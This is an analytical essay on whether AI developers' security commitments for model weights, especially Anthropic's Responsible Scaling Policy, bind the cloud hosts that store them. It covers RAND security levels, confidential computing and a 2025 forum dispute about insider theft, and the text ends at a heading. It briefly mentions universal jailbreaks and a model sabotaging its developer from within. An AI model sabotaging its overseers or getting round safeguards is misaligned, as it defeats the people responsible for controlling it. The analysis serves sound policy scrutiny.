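# Whether frontier AI developers' security commitments bind their cloud hosts

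## What a safety framework promises and where the weights are held

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework, a policy that covers, among other things, how well the company will protect its models from theft. Many of those models run in data centres that belong to another company, called a cloud host, which neither wrote nor signed the developer's framework. Whether the developer's promise holds in the host's data centres therefore depends on the wording of the framework, what the host has agreed to, and what the law requires of each company.

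Suppose a technician at a cloud host, who is authorized to be in the server room, copies a developer's newest model and leaves with it. The technician has almost certainly committed a crime and broken an employment contract. It is harder to tell whether the host, the developer, both or neither broke a promise.

### Model weights and the stolen copy

The technician has taken a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well, and the finished set holds nearly everything the model can do. A report on protecting weights from theft by the research organisation RAND (2024) describes them as the combined product of expensive computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, on RAND's estimate,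 could run the copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement into which the numbers fit, but might work it out from the structure of the weights. These are 2024 figures for older models, but training a model still costs far more than running a copy of it.

Frameworks are mainly concerned that a developer whose weights are stolen loses control over misuse. A developer controls misuse by filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. These controls run on the servers around the model, so they don't apply to someone running a stolen copy on private machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety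 Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, states that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the weights are securely in the developer's possession. The developer also can't recall a copy once it has spread. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### What the framework commits the developer to

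A safety framework is a developer's commitment to apply stronger safeguards and security once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The developer sets a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. The first such policy dates from September 2023. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one, and eleven of the policies addressed the security of model weights. The twelve included Amazon and Microsoft, which build their own models and also host other companies' models.

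Developers make different kinds of security promises. In the versions METR compared, some of which the companies have since replaced, Anthropic named groups of attackers against whom it would be "highly protected", OpenAI listed practices such as access management and layered defences, and Google DeepMind recommended a numbered security level for each dangerous capability. None of these promises guarantees that no theft will happen. If the technician succeeds, that is evidence that protection fell short of the promised standard, but someone would still have to show which measure was missing or too weak.

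Google DeepMind aligned its numbers with a scale from the RAND report, which ranks security by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
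| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such states put first |

RAND requires that a system at any of the lower four levels "can likely thwart" the attacker. At SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says the levels are guidance, not a compliance regime. It still uses the framework, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) adapts to the methods and know-how behind AI systems.

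The technician first appears on this scale at SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. However, its example of an insider is a company's own employee, and it lists vendors with access to information separately, as a form of supply-chain attack. It is therefore debatable whether a host's staff count as the developer's insiders. The label matters less under RAND's full SL3 benchmark, which also requires supply-chain security to match the organisation's own. A developer that meets the full benchmark has to deal with the technician under one heading or the other, but a developer that has adopted only the list of attackers may not have to.

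### What hosting involves

A developer that sells a model through a cloud host gives the host a copy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock, and its *Data protection* page describes the procedure. AWS keeps one account per developer in every region where Bedrock operates, and the Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training the model and puts it in that developer's accounts. From then on, the developer has no access to the accounts or to Bedrock's logs. If the technician copied a model out of one of these accounts, the developer would have no records of its own from the account and would depend on AWS to notice and report the theft.

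Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models, which it hosts in its own Azure environment and keeps apart from any service that OpenAI operates. In a general description of its AI platforms, Microsoft calls models "just software" running in Azure virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. A hosted model therefore inherits both the strengths and the weaknesses of the cloud it runs on. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with METR's condition about possession because, under a literal reading, weights in an account that only the host can open are no longer in the developer's possession.

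Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk, because a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a chip cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them to answer a question. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that the decrypted weights then pass through the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Cohere is an AI developer that sells a protected hosting service, so it has an interest in making this point, but the fact is uncontroversial. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider as a highly privileged party that, without special protection, can read anything in the machine's memory.

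The special protection is confidential computing, in which the hardware seals off part of the memory from the machine's owner. In the design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer sends its weights encrypted, and the host's machine must prove cryptographically that it is running approved hardware and software before a separate service releases the key into the sealed area. The host can then run the model but cannot read it. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design blocks an administrator who tries to read memory or pull unencrypted weights off a disk, but not physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, or a corrupt administrator of the key service. RAND placed confidential computing at SL4 and considered it unready for production in mid-2024. Anthropic has since announced, in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, joint research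 on using the technique to improve the security of its weights. A published design is not evidence that a given host uses it for a given model.

Hardware can do only part of the job, because the host still decides who enters the building, whom to employ, which machines to buy and how quickly to repair a flaw. RAND wrote its security measures for AI developers to implement, but a developer cannot carry out all of them on another company's premises. These include guarded data centres and logged visitors at SL2, and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3. RAND also advises keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, but selling through several hosts in many regions increases that number.

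Hosting can still be a good choice for security. RAND observes that organisations gain a good deal of protection by using modern cloud providers, and a large host may well guard a building better than a young AI company could. The difficulty is control, because the developer made the promise but the host can keep or break it.

### Outside hosts in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its Claude models were the only frontier models available on all three of the largest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Who operates the models varies by service. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude within its own security boundary. In May, AWS (2026) added the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and which processes customers' data outside that boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* presents the choice between the two as a matter of who operates the service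 and which features customers get. On Azure, Anthropic operates the model and Microsoft's cloud hosts it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

OpenAI's models were for years associated with Microsoft's cloud. They reached Amazon Bedrock in spring 2026, at first as a limited preview, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*. In August Amazon added two OpenAI models for cybersecurity work, open only to eligible customers. OpenAI's flagship model followed on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). By then, a technician at a host could have had access to a model that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

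| Developer | Outside host (October 2026) | Who operates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, through Bedrock | AWS |
| Anthropic | Amazon, through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, outside the AWS security boundary |
| Anthropic | Microsoft, through Foundry on Azure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Google, through Vertex AI | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, through Azure | Microsoft |
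| OpenAI | Amazon, through Bedrock | AWS |
| Google | None listed | Google, on its own cloud |

The table covers only prominent public offers, so Google's entry does not prove that Gemini models never run on other companies' machines. The table also understates how much the hosts hold. Anthropic reported in April that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and it calls AWS its primary training provider. Weights can therefore be on a host's hardware from the day they are created, long before any customer can use the model.

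What the host's staff can access depends partly on who operates the model. A developer that runs the software itself can keep its own logs and perhaps its own keys, which may leave the host's staff with access only to the physical machines. If the host runs everything, its staff may also have administrative access. Most of what is published about these services covers customers' data, however, and leaves it largely unclear who is responsible for the weights.

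### Three ways a commitment can bind

A framework is a company's statement about its own conduct, and a developer's cloud host is not a party to it. Even a contract does not ordinarily impose duties on outsiders, a rule lawyers call privity. Similarly, a warehouse that stores a manufacturer's goods must follow the storage contract and the law, but it does not thereby take on the manufacturer's published safety policy, even if it knows about the policy. Some statutes, including California's SB 53, now require developers to follow their own frameworks, but that duty falls on the developer rather than the host.

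The host may owe a **direct obligation**, a duty of its own under a law, a contract or its own published promise. AWS, for example, accepts responsibility for protecting the infrastructure that runs its cloud. If a host has promised to keep its staff away from hosted weights and the technician copies a model anyway, the host has failed in its own duty. The developer may have broken no commitment if its framework covers only systems it runs itself. Who can act on the failure depends on the source of the duty. A regulator can enforce a statute and a customer can enforce a contract, but breaking a promise on a web page may do little more than embarrass the host unless the law on misleading claims applies.

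With a **flow-down clause**, the developer writes its own security duties into the hosting contract. European data-protection law similarly requires a company that processes personal data for another to pass its duties on to any subcontractor. Developers can evidently get hosts to accept some operating terms. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, certain developers require Amazon to have people review customers' content as a condition of access to their models, though that term addresses abuse by customers, not theft of weights. If a hosting contract forbids what the technician did, or requires controls that would have prevented it, the host has broken the contract, and the developer can seek damages or withdraw its models. Outsiders usually can do neither, and they may not know that the clause exists, since hosting contracts are mostly confidential. Whether the developer has also broken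 its framework depends on the framework's wording. It has not if it promised only to impose terms on its suppliers.

The duty may also remain the **developer's own obligation** wherever the weights are, so that a failure by the host counts as a failure by the developer. Anthropic's clause on third-party environments suggests this reading, because it required Anthropic to document how its models would meet its security criteria even on a partner's systems. On this reading, the technician's theft can put the developer in breach of its framework even though none of its own staff did anything wrong. If the host made no promise and signed no such clause, it has broken no commitment about the weights, though general law may still impose duties on it.

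The three can apply together, but each has a different weakness on its own. A developer that keeps the whole obligation without a flow-down clause has promised something it cannot carry out, because it has no right to search the technician's bag or inspect the server room. A flow-down clause without a public commitment protects the developer's interests, but everyone else has to trust the developer to enforce it. A host's direct obligation may be less demanding than the developer's framework. If the framework calls for protection against insiders but the host has agreed only to guard the doors and log visitors, the technician on the staff list can leave with the model without the host breaching its obligation.

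## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and third-party environments

In the 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to write its safety measures into partners' contracts, which would have created a flow-down clause. In October 2024 it replaced that promise with one to document how its models would meet its own security criteria on a partner's systems. The current version contains neither promise, although Anthropic still commits to reviewing major contracts.

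Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy, and the newest is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. The early versions sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 is for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Each level has a deployment standard for misuse and a security standard for theft.

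| Version | In force from | Models on partners' systems | Insiders at ASL-3 | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Contracts must bind partners to the same or similar safety measures | Insider-threat programme with multi-party controls | Anthropic checks distribution contracts |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | October 2024 | Anthropic documents how its models meet its criteria | Most insider risk in scope | A named officer reviews major contracts |
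| 2.2 | May 2025 | Unchanged | Only "basic" insider risk in scope | Unchanged |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | No specific clause | No definition | Officer's review kept |

### The 2023 promise to bind partners

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) included a commitment about Anthropic's distribution partners, the companies through which customers reach its models. Anthropic reasoned that because these partners did much to spread its models, it had to ensure they followed its safety protocols. Each contract had to include a mechanism holding the partner to "the same or similar safety measures" as Anthropic's own, and the policy gave similar security measures as an example. Anthropic also promised to check the contracts for compatibility with its safety levels.

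This version came closer than any later one to putting a duty on a host, but it bound only Anthropic. If Anthropic had signed a contract without the mechanism, the host would have had no duty under the policy, and Anthropic would have broken its own commitment by signing, even before any theft.

The phrase "same or similar" also allowed Anthropic to accept a host's controls in place of its own, which is sensible when the host is a large cloud company but makes a breach of the commitment hard to identify. The commitment covered distribution partners, so a company that only rented Anthropic machines for training may have fallen outside it. Because hosting contracts are mostly confidential, outsiders could not check whether any contained the mechanism.

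Anthropic's planned measures for ASL-3 included software limits to keep third-party services from accessing weights directly. This probably referred to outside tools connected to Anthropic's own systems, although read literally, it would have ruled out giving a host a copy of the model.

### From contracts to documentation

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, replaced the contract clause with a clause on third-party environments, which appears in both the standard against misuse and the standard against theft. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, the task of reviewing major contracts for consistency with it.

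Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes the changes the company considered most notable, and the removal of the contract clause is not among them. It mentions that the officer's duties grew, so Anthropic may have regarded the contract review as a replacement. If so, the replacement is weaker, because the officer checks contracts against the policy, and once the policy no longer required partners to accept similar measures, a contract without them could pass.

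Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was to prescribe fewer specific measures and concentrate on results. In a published review of its first year under the policy, it admitted several shortfalls, all in how it had tested its models. One round of tests, for example, finished three days late. Nothing in the review suggests that the partner clause had caused trouble.

### The ASL-3 Security Standard

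Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections later that month with the release of Claude Opus 4. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

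Anthropic left out state programmes that target it specifically, whether through new attack methods or a compromised insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to the harm such groups can already do.

Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria to show that it met the standard. First, it had to work out who might attack the weights and how. Second, it had to follow established security frameworks, including physical security, access controls and monitoring, work it expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Third, it had to plan audits that included checks on a sample of controls and independent testing by expert attackers. Fourth, it had to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even in a partner's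 environment with different safeguards.

This last criterion is better read as requiring the models to meet the other three criteria wherever they ran, with a document explaining how, than as requiring only the document. Anthropic could not document *how* a model would meet the criteria if the model was not going to meet them, and the clause was itself part of the test for being highly protected. The reference to different safeguards suggests that a host could achieve the required result by its own methods.

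On either reading, the duty was Anthropic's own obligation, without a flow-down clause to support it. The clause mentioned the partner only to specify where the model was. It imposed no duty on the partner, and it did not require Anthropic to obtain a contractual promise, a right to inspect or notice after a break-in.

That made the obligation hard for Anthropic to carry out alone. It could write down the threats to weights in AWS's accounts without help, but it needed AWS's permission to test a sample of AWS's controls or send expert attackers into its data centres. Anthropic would have needed an audit right, or at least access to the findings of AWS's own auditors. Its contracts may provide either one, but the policy did not commit Anthropic to getting them.

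Two other provisions were relevant to cloud hosts. Anthropic's baseline ASL-2 standard required regular reviews of vendors' and suppliers' security, and "suppliers" would ordinarily include a cloud host. The Responsible Scaling Officer's contract review also applied to "deployment partnerships", which plainly include arrangements like Bedrock. Both were Anthropic's own checks, and neither put a duty on the host.

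Anthropic was also responsible for imposing the consequences on itself if it fell short. If it could not meet the standard immediately, it could adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. As a last resort, it promised to delete them. Developers have no access to the accounts that hold their models on Bedrock, so Anthropic would have had to ask AWS to delete any copy there.

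Outsiders had little chance to judge whether the partner criterion was met. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. The officer or the chief executive also resolved any unintentional ambiguity in the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissioned an outside review, which covered only whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a document about hosts existed without assessing whether the hosts were secure.

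Anthropic's published plans for the ASL-3 security controls were mostly about systems it runs itself. In non-binding descriptions from October 2024, Anthropic said it would require more than one person to authorise access to weights, replace standing access with temporary access, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. It also planned regular audits of its cloud environments, mainly to find configuration mistakes. When it activated the standard, it added limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These controls are good protection against the theft of a very large file, but AWS would have to install them in any environment that it runs.

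### The insider footnote and the May 2025 amendment

"Internal employees" were in scope in every 2.x version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but a footnote limited which insider risks were covered. In version 2.1, which applied until May 2025, the footnote committed the company to controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 narrowed the commitment to "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

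Anthropic distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, regardless of skill. It defined a basic insider as someone without standing or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to such systems or can request temporary access. Moving staff from standing to temporary access makes theft harder but leaves them out of scope, because anyone who can request access is still excluded.

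Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capability thresholds that triggered the standard. The danger from a model that helps amateurs make weapons comes from many people using it without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards for anyone who copies it) than from theft. It added that the relatively few employees who could steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. For a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

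Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticised the change that month. He objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement only days before announcing that it had met it. He also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what share of its staff could access systems that process weights. If the share is large, he argued, the exclusion weakens protection against outside criminals too, since they commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He disputed Anthropic's reasons as well, arguing that a stolen model could spread widely and that a less careful developer could use one capable of research to speed up its own work.

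Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision to a footnote. The revision is short, but its effect depends on how many people have access. Anthropic's reasoning about amateurs is plausible, since a jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people. However, Anthropic can fix a jailbreak in a model it controls but cannot recall a stolen copy. Greenblatt's point about timing is a fair criticism of the process, though it does not show that the earlier requirement was right.

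Neither the footnote nor Anthropic's explanation of the amendment specifies whether a host's employees count as insiders. If they do, a technician who works on the machines that run the model is out of scope, because the technician has standing access to systems that process weights. A colleague without that access is in scope, though much less likely to succeed. On this reading, Anthropic's argument about a "relatively small number of employees" also has to cover staff with comparable access at every host, and Anthropic's own headcount gives little indication of how many people that is.

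On the other reading, only Anthropic's own staff are insiders. The exclusion then does not apply to the technician, and Anthropic has to treat someone already inside the server room as an outside attacker. A technician acting alone does not fit neatly into any category on either of Anthropic's lists, though the general promise of protection against "most attackers" may still apply. A theft ordered by the host's management would look more like corporate espionage, which was expressly in scope and became the subject of a public dispute later in 2025. A state that recruited the technician for a targeted theft would be out of scope on either reading.

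### What version 3 kept

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause on third-party environments. The changelog lists no individual changes for this version and refers readers to an announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and add transparency and accountability.

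Version 3.0 keeps the contract review, with a small change in wording that could matter for hosts. Version 2.2 had the officer review "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)", while version 3.0 replaces "i.e." with "e.g.", which makes deployment partnerships an example of a major contract instead of the definition. The officer's review can now extend to a contract for the computing power on which Anthropic trains its models, which the earlier wording seemed to leave out. This is useful because weights are on a host's hardware from the start of training. However, the review still binds only Anthropic, and the policy now contains less for a contract to be consistent with.

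Version 3.0 also changed how firmly Anthropic commits itself. Earlier versions promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that this could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore lists Anthropic's own plans and its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns of a table. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of competitors, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

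The four revisions since then have kept this structure. They adjust capability thresholds, give the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, and change how Anthropic reports on risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the contract review but no clause on partners' systems. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

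Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The plan lists several safeguards against misuse but describes security only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. A footnote says that the column containing this plan summarizes commitments made elsewhere and is not a separate set of plans.

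It is debatable whether this promise preserves the old clause on partners. To meet the ASL-3 standard under version 2.2, Anthropic had to document how its models met the criteria on partners' systems. Any protections it arranged with hosts for that purpose were arguably part of its ASL-3 protections, which it has promised not to weaken. But Anthropic has since decided that lists of required controls were too rigid, and it now uses the safety levels only to describe its current protections. That makes it hard to argue that a documentation requirement from a superseded version still applies.

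The most reasonable conclusion is that Anthropic must maintain the protections in third-party environments but need not document them there. Outsiders have never seen these protections described, so if Anthropic agreed to weaker controls at one of its hosts, nobody outside the two companies would have an earlier description to compare them with.

For the same class of models, Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that theft of its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation has no exception for copies held by other companies, so a developer could hardly make that argument convincingly without covering its hosts' data centres. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but says it cannot guarantee that it will.

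### Hosts that are also developers

The recommendations are much stricter for models that could automate AI research or otherwise dramatically accelerate it, calling for security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against many state-sponsored groups. Anthropic adds the qualification that developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers not covered by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies under such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model ...". The passage has been in the policy since version 3.0.

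The reasoning is that the policy exists to prevent catastrophes, not to protect trade secrets. If a rival under the same safety rules stole a model, the developer would suffer a serious commercial loss, but the rival would still have to apply adequate safeguards to the stolen copy. Money spent defending against that rival would do little for public safety.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host Claude and also develop their own models. If all three joined a credible regime, Anthropic could follow its own recommendation and stop treating them as potential thieves, even though they have better access to its weights than any other outside company. A host that develops no frontier models might not be covered by a regime written for developers. Anthropic would then have to keep treating that host as a potential thief, even though it has less use for a stolen model.

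The passage would not excuse a developer from guarding against the technician, because a regime that binds a company does not stop one of its employees from stealing for money or for a foreign state. In the same row of the table, Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees and "other insiders with maximal levels of access" gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This is far more demanding than the May 2025 footnote, which excluded anyone with access to the relevant systems. "Other insiders" could reasonably include a host's staff, although the measures Anthropic suggests are for a developer's own employees and contractors.

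The passage does not currently change Anthropic's duties, because it is a recommendation for the industry, applies only to very capable models, and assumes a regime that Anthropic describes as still to be built. It also leaves open who would decide whether a regime is credible, and a developer with commercial reasons to trust its largest host would not be the best judge.

### Risk Reports and what Anthropic may redact

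Since version 3.0, the policy has also required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic has issued two, in February and August 2026, and says the second covers its models and actions up to 15 July. Each report must describe the security measures in place for the models it covers and discuss how effective they are. These reports are now the natural place for Anthropic to explain how it protects weights in other companies' data centres, though the policy does not specifically require it to discuss hosts.

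Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the protections it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes. If it wrote that a host's staff could not open the accounts holding its weights, and that later changed, it would have to disclose the change, generally in a later report. The host would have no such duty. Anthropic could disclose the change only if it knew about it, which is another reason for it to want a right to audit the host or a contract requiring the host to notify it.

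The public may not see the relevant pages, because Anthropic allows itself to redact material to protect confidential business information, to keep attackers from exploiting it, and to honour contractual obligations to third parties. A description of a host's defences could qualify on all three grounds, and a confidentiality clause in the hosting contract could be enough alone. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published account of how AWS guards the weights would also help a thief. But it means a host can help determine, through its contract, how much the public learns about its security.

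Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show the full report to at least 200 employees and mark each redaction in the public version, with a brief reason where possible. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The reviewer sees nearly all of the report and comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified. A reviewer could therefore tell the public that the section on hosts was inadequate without revealing its contents. For models below the threshold, the policy does not require an outside review unless the Trust requests one.

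Anthropic has disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, on human-feedback platforms, where people rate a model's responses. The gap involved misuse filters rather than weights, so it is not evidence that any host's security failed. But it shows that a safeguard can be missing from one environment for most of a year without anyone correcting it, which suggests that someone should check each place where a model runs. A missing control over weights on Bedrock could be even harder for Anthropic to notice, because AWS keeps the logs there.

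## The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, and he did not believe it could stop spies who worked for its cloud hosts. Two Anthropic employees replied that the policy did not cover his scenario. The argument soon came to depend on the word "insider", and the two sides never agreed whether it includes people who work for a host.

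Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, had mentioned the issue on the forum more than two months before Habryka's post. Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument privately before he published it, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would also host Claude.

### From the policy to the server room

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues from the list of attackers in version 2.2 of the policy, which was then in force. The list includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Habryka read the security commitment as covering them.

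Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded from its security commitment about ten non-state groups that had a state's resources or backing and could develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Habryka considered whether this exclusion might cover Anthropic's cloud hosts. He objected that no state would be behind the theft, that a team with physical access would not need a new kind of attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly stop at ten.

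The first two replies are weak. The exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not on the method it uses in a particular theft, and a group with a state's resources qualifies even if no state backs it. Google and Microsoft both employ people to find unknown software flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that a stolen model would add little to the harm such groups can already do, and that reasoning also applies to a company with advanced models of its own. Habryka's point about numbers is harder to answer. Even so, this exclusion was probably Anthropic's best textual defence against the charge about the three companies, and neither employee used it in the public exchange.

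Habryka next argued that Claude's weights were in the hosts' data centres, inferring this from the many regions where Amazon and Google offered Claude and from Microsoft's new offer. Availability in a region does not prove that a particular building holds a copy, but AWS says it copies developers' models into accounts it runs, which supports his claim about Amazon. The promise applied only to models under the ASL-3 standard, which did not include the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

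He also inferred that the weights were in ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions that hosts take in the high-security clouds they run for governments. This inference is less certain, because Anthropic could have negotiated special terms and kept them confidential.

Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of the three companies could then order a team into a data centre and give it virtually unlimited access to machines running Claude. The executive might have the access logs altered, or have a new copy of the model started on a machine the team chose. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had access to cameras in these buildings or to logs that a host could not falsify. Even if it did, it could hardly check that a machine was where the host claimed.

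He concluded that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty. If so, Anthropic was not highly protected against a class of attackers it had listed, and was probably in breach.

This reasoning has a gap. Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers' attempts", so some attempts could succeed without breaking the promise, and most corporate espionage teams do not work for a company that hosts Claude. Habryka's best answer is that large technology companies and AI developers have the strongest motive to steal a model. He asked what Toyota would do with one. A promise about corporate espionage would therefore exclude some of the likeliest attackers if it did not cover the three hosts.

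Habryka did not think Anthropic was especially reckless to use its cloud hosts. He considered its security promises unrealistically aggressive, and he mainly cared whether the policy meant anything. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other hosts' and that many more groups could therefore steal Claude from them. He offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation and stressed that he was not confident.

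### Guesses about motive

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. No data supports either figure, and both are hard to check afterwards because a successful theft might never become public.

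The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka on Twitter that there was roughly zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. Hodak argued that a theft would almost certainly be a felony and that executives would go to prison. Habryka replied that people at Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud despite the penalties, and for what he considered much less gain.

He also described conditions under which the theft might be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, and the theft breaks even if getting caught would cost 30% of that value. Habryka thought such conditions could arise within months but did not claim they already existed. The calculation treats the company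 as the decision-maker, but the executive who gives the order risks prison, while most of the gain goes to shareholders.

The likelihood of an attack affects the danger more than it affects whether Anthropic broke its commitment. Anthropic had listed the classes of attackers it promised to defend against, regardless of their motivation, so it could lack a promised defence even if nobody was likely to test it. It could reply that a high chance of getting caught is itself a form of protection, and Habryka suspected that it held this kind of view. That risk should deter a company with a reputation to lose more than a technician who plans to disappear with a copy.

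### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, and agreed that such exceptions would have violated the policy. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

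A senior security official at Anthropic conceded that exempting a host from the standard would have put Anthropic in breach, and he did not make this depend on what the host had agreed to. That supports reading the third-party clause as the developer's own obligation, but it does not help outsiders check what protections the hosts have.

Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with senior executives' support. Habryka wrote that Anthropic was in compliance if Clinton was confident of this, though he remained sceptical with only Clinton's word to go on. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

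Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work mainly on the policy, gave the same answer in public. He wrote that the amendment put the scenario out of scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

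The two replies are consistent if Anthropic applied one standard everywhere and that standard did not cover insiders with enough access. In that case, Clinton's assurance is narrower than it first sounds, because applying the standard to hosts without exceptions also means applying its exclusions there. The exclusion for insiders reads as if Anthropic wrote it for its own trusted employees, but it would also apply to people at other companies whom Anthropic does not hire, supervise or dismiss.

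### Who counts as an insider

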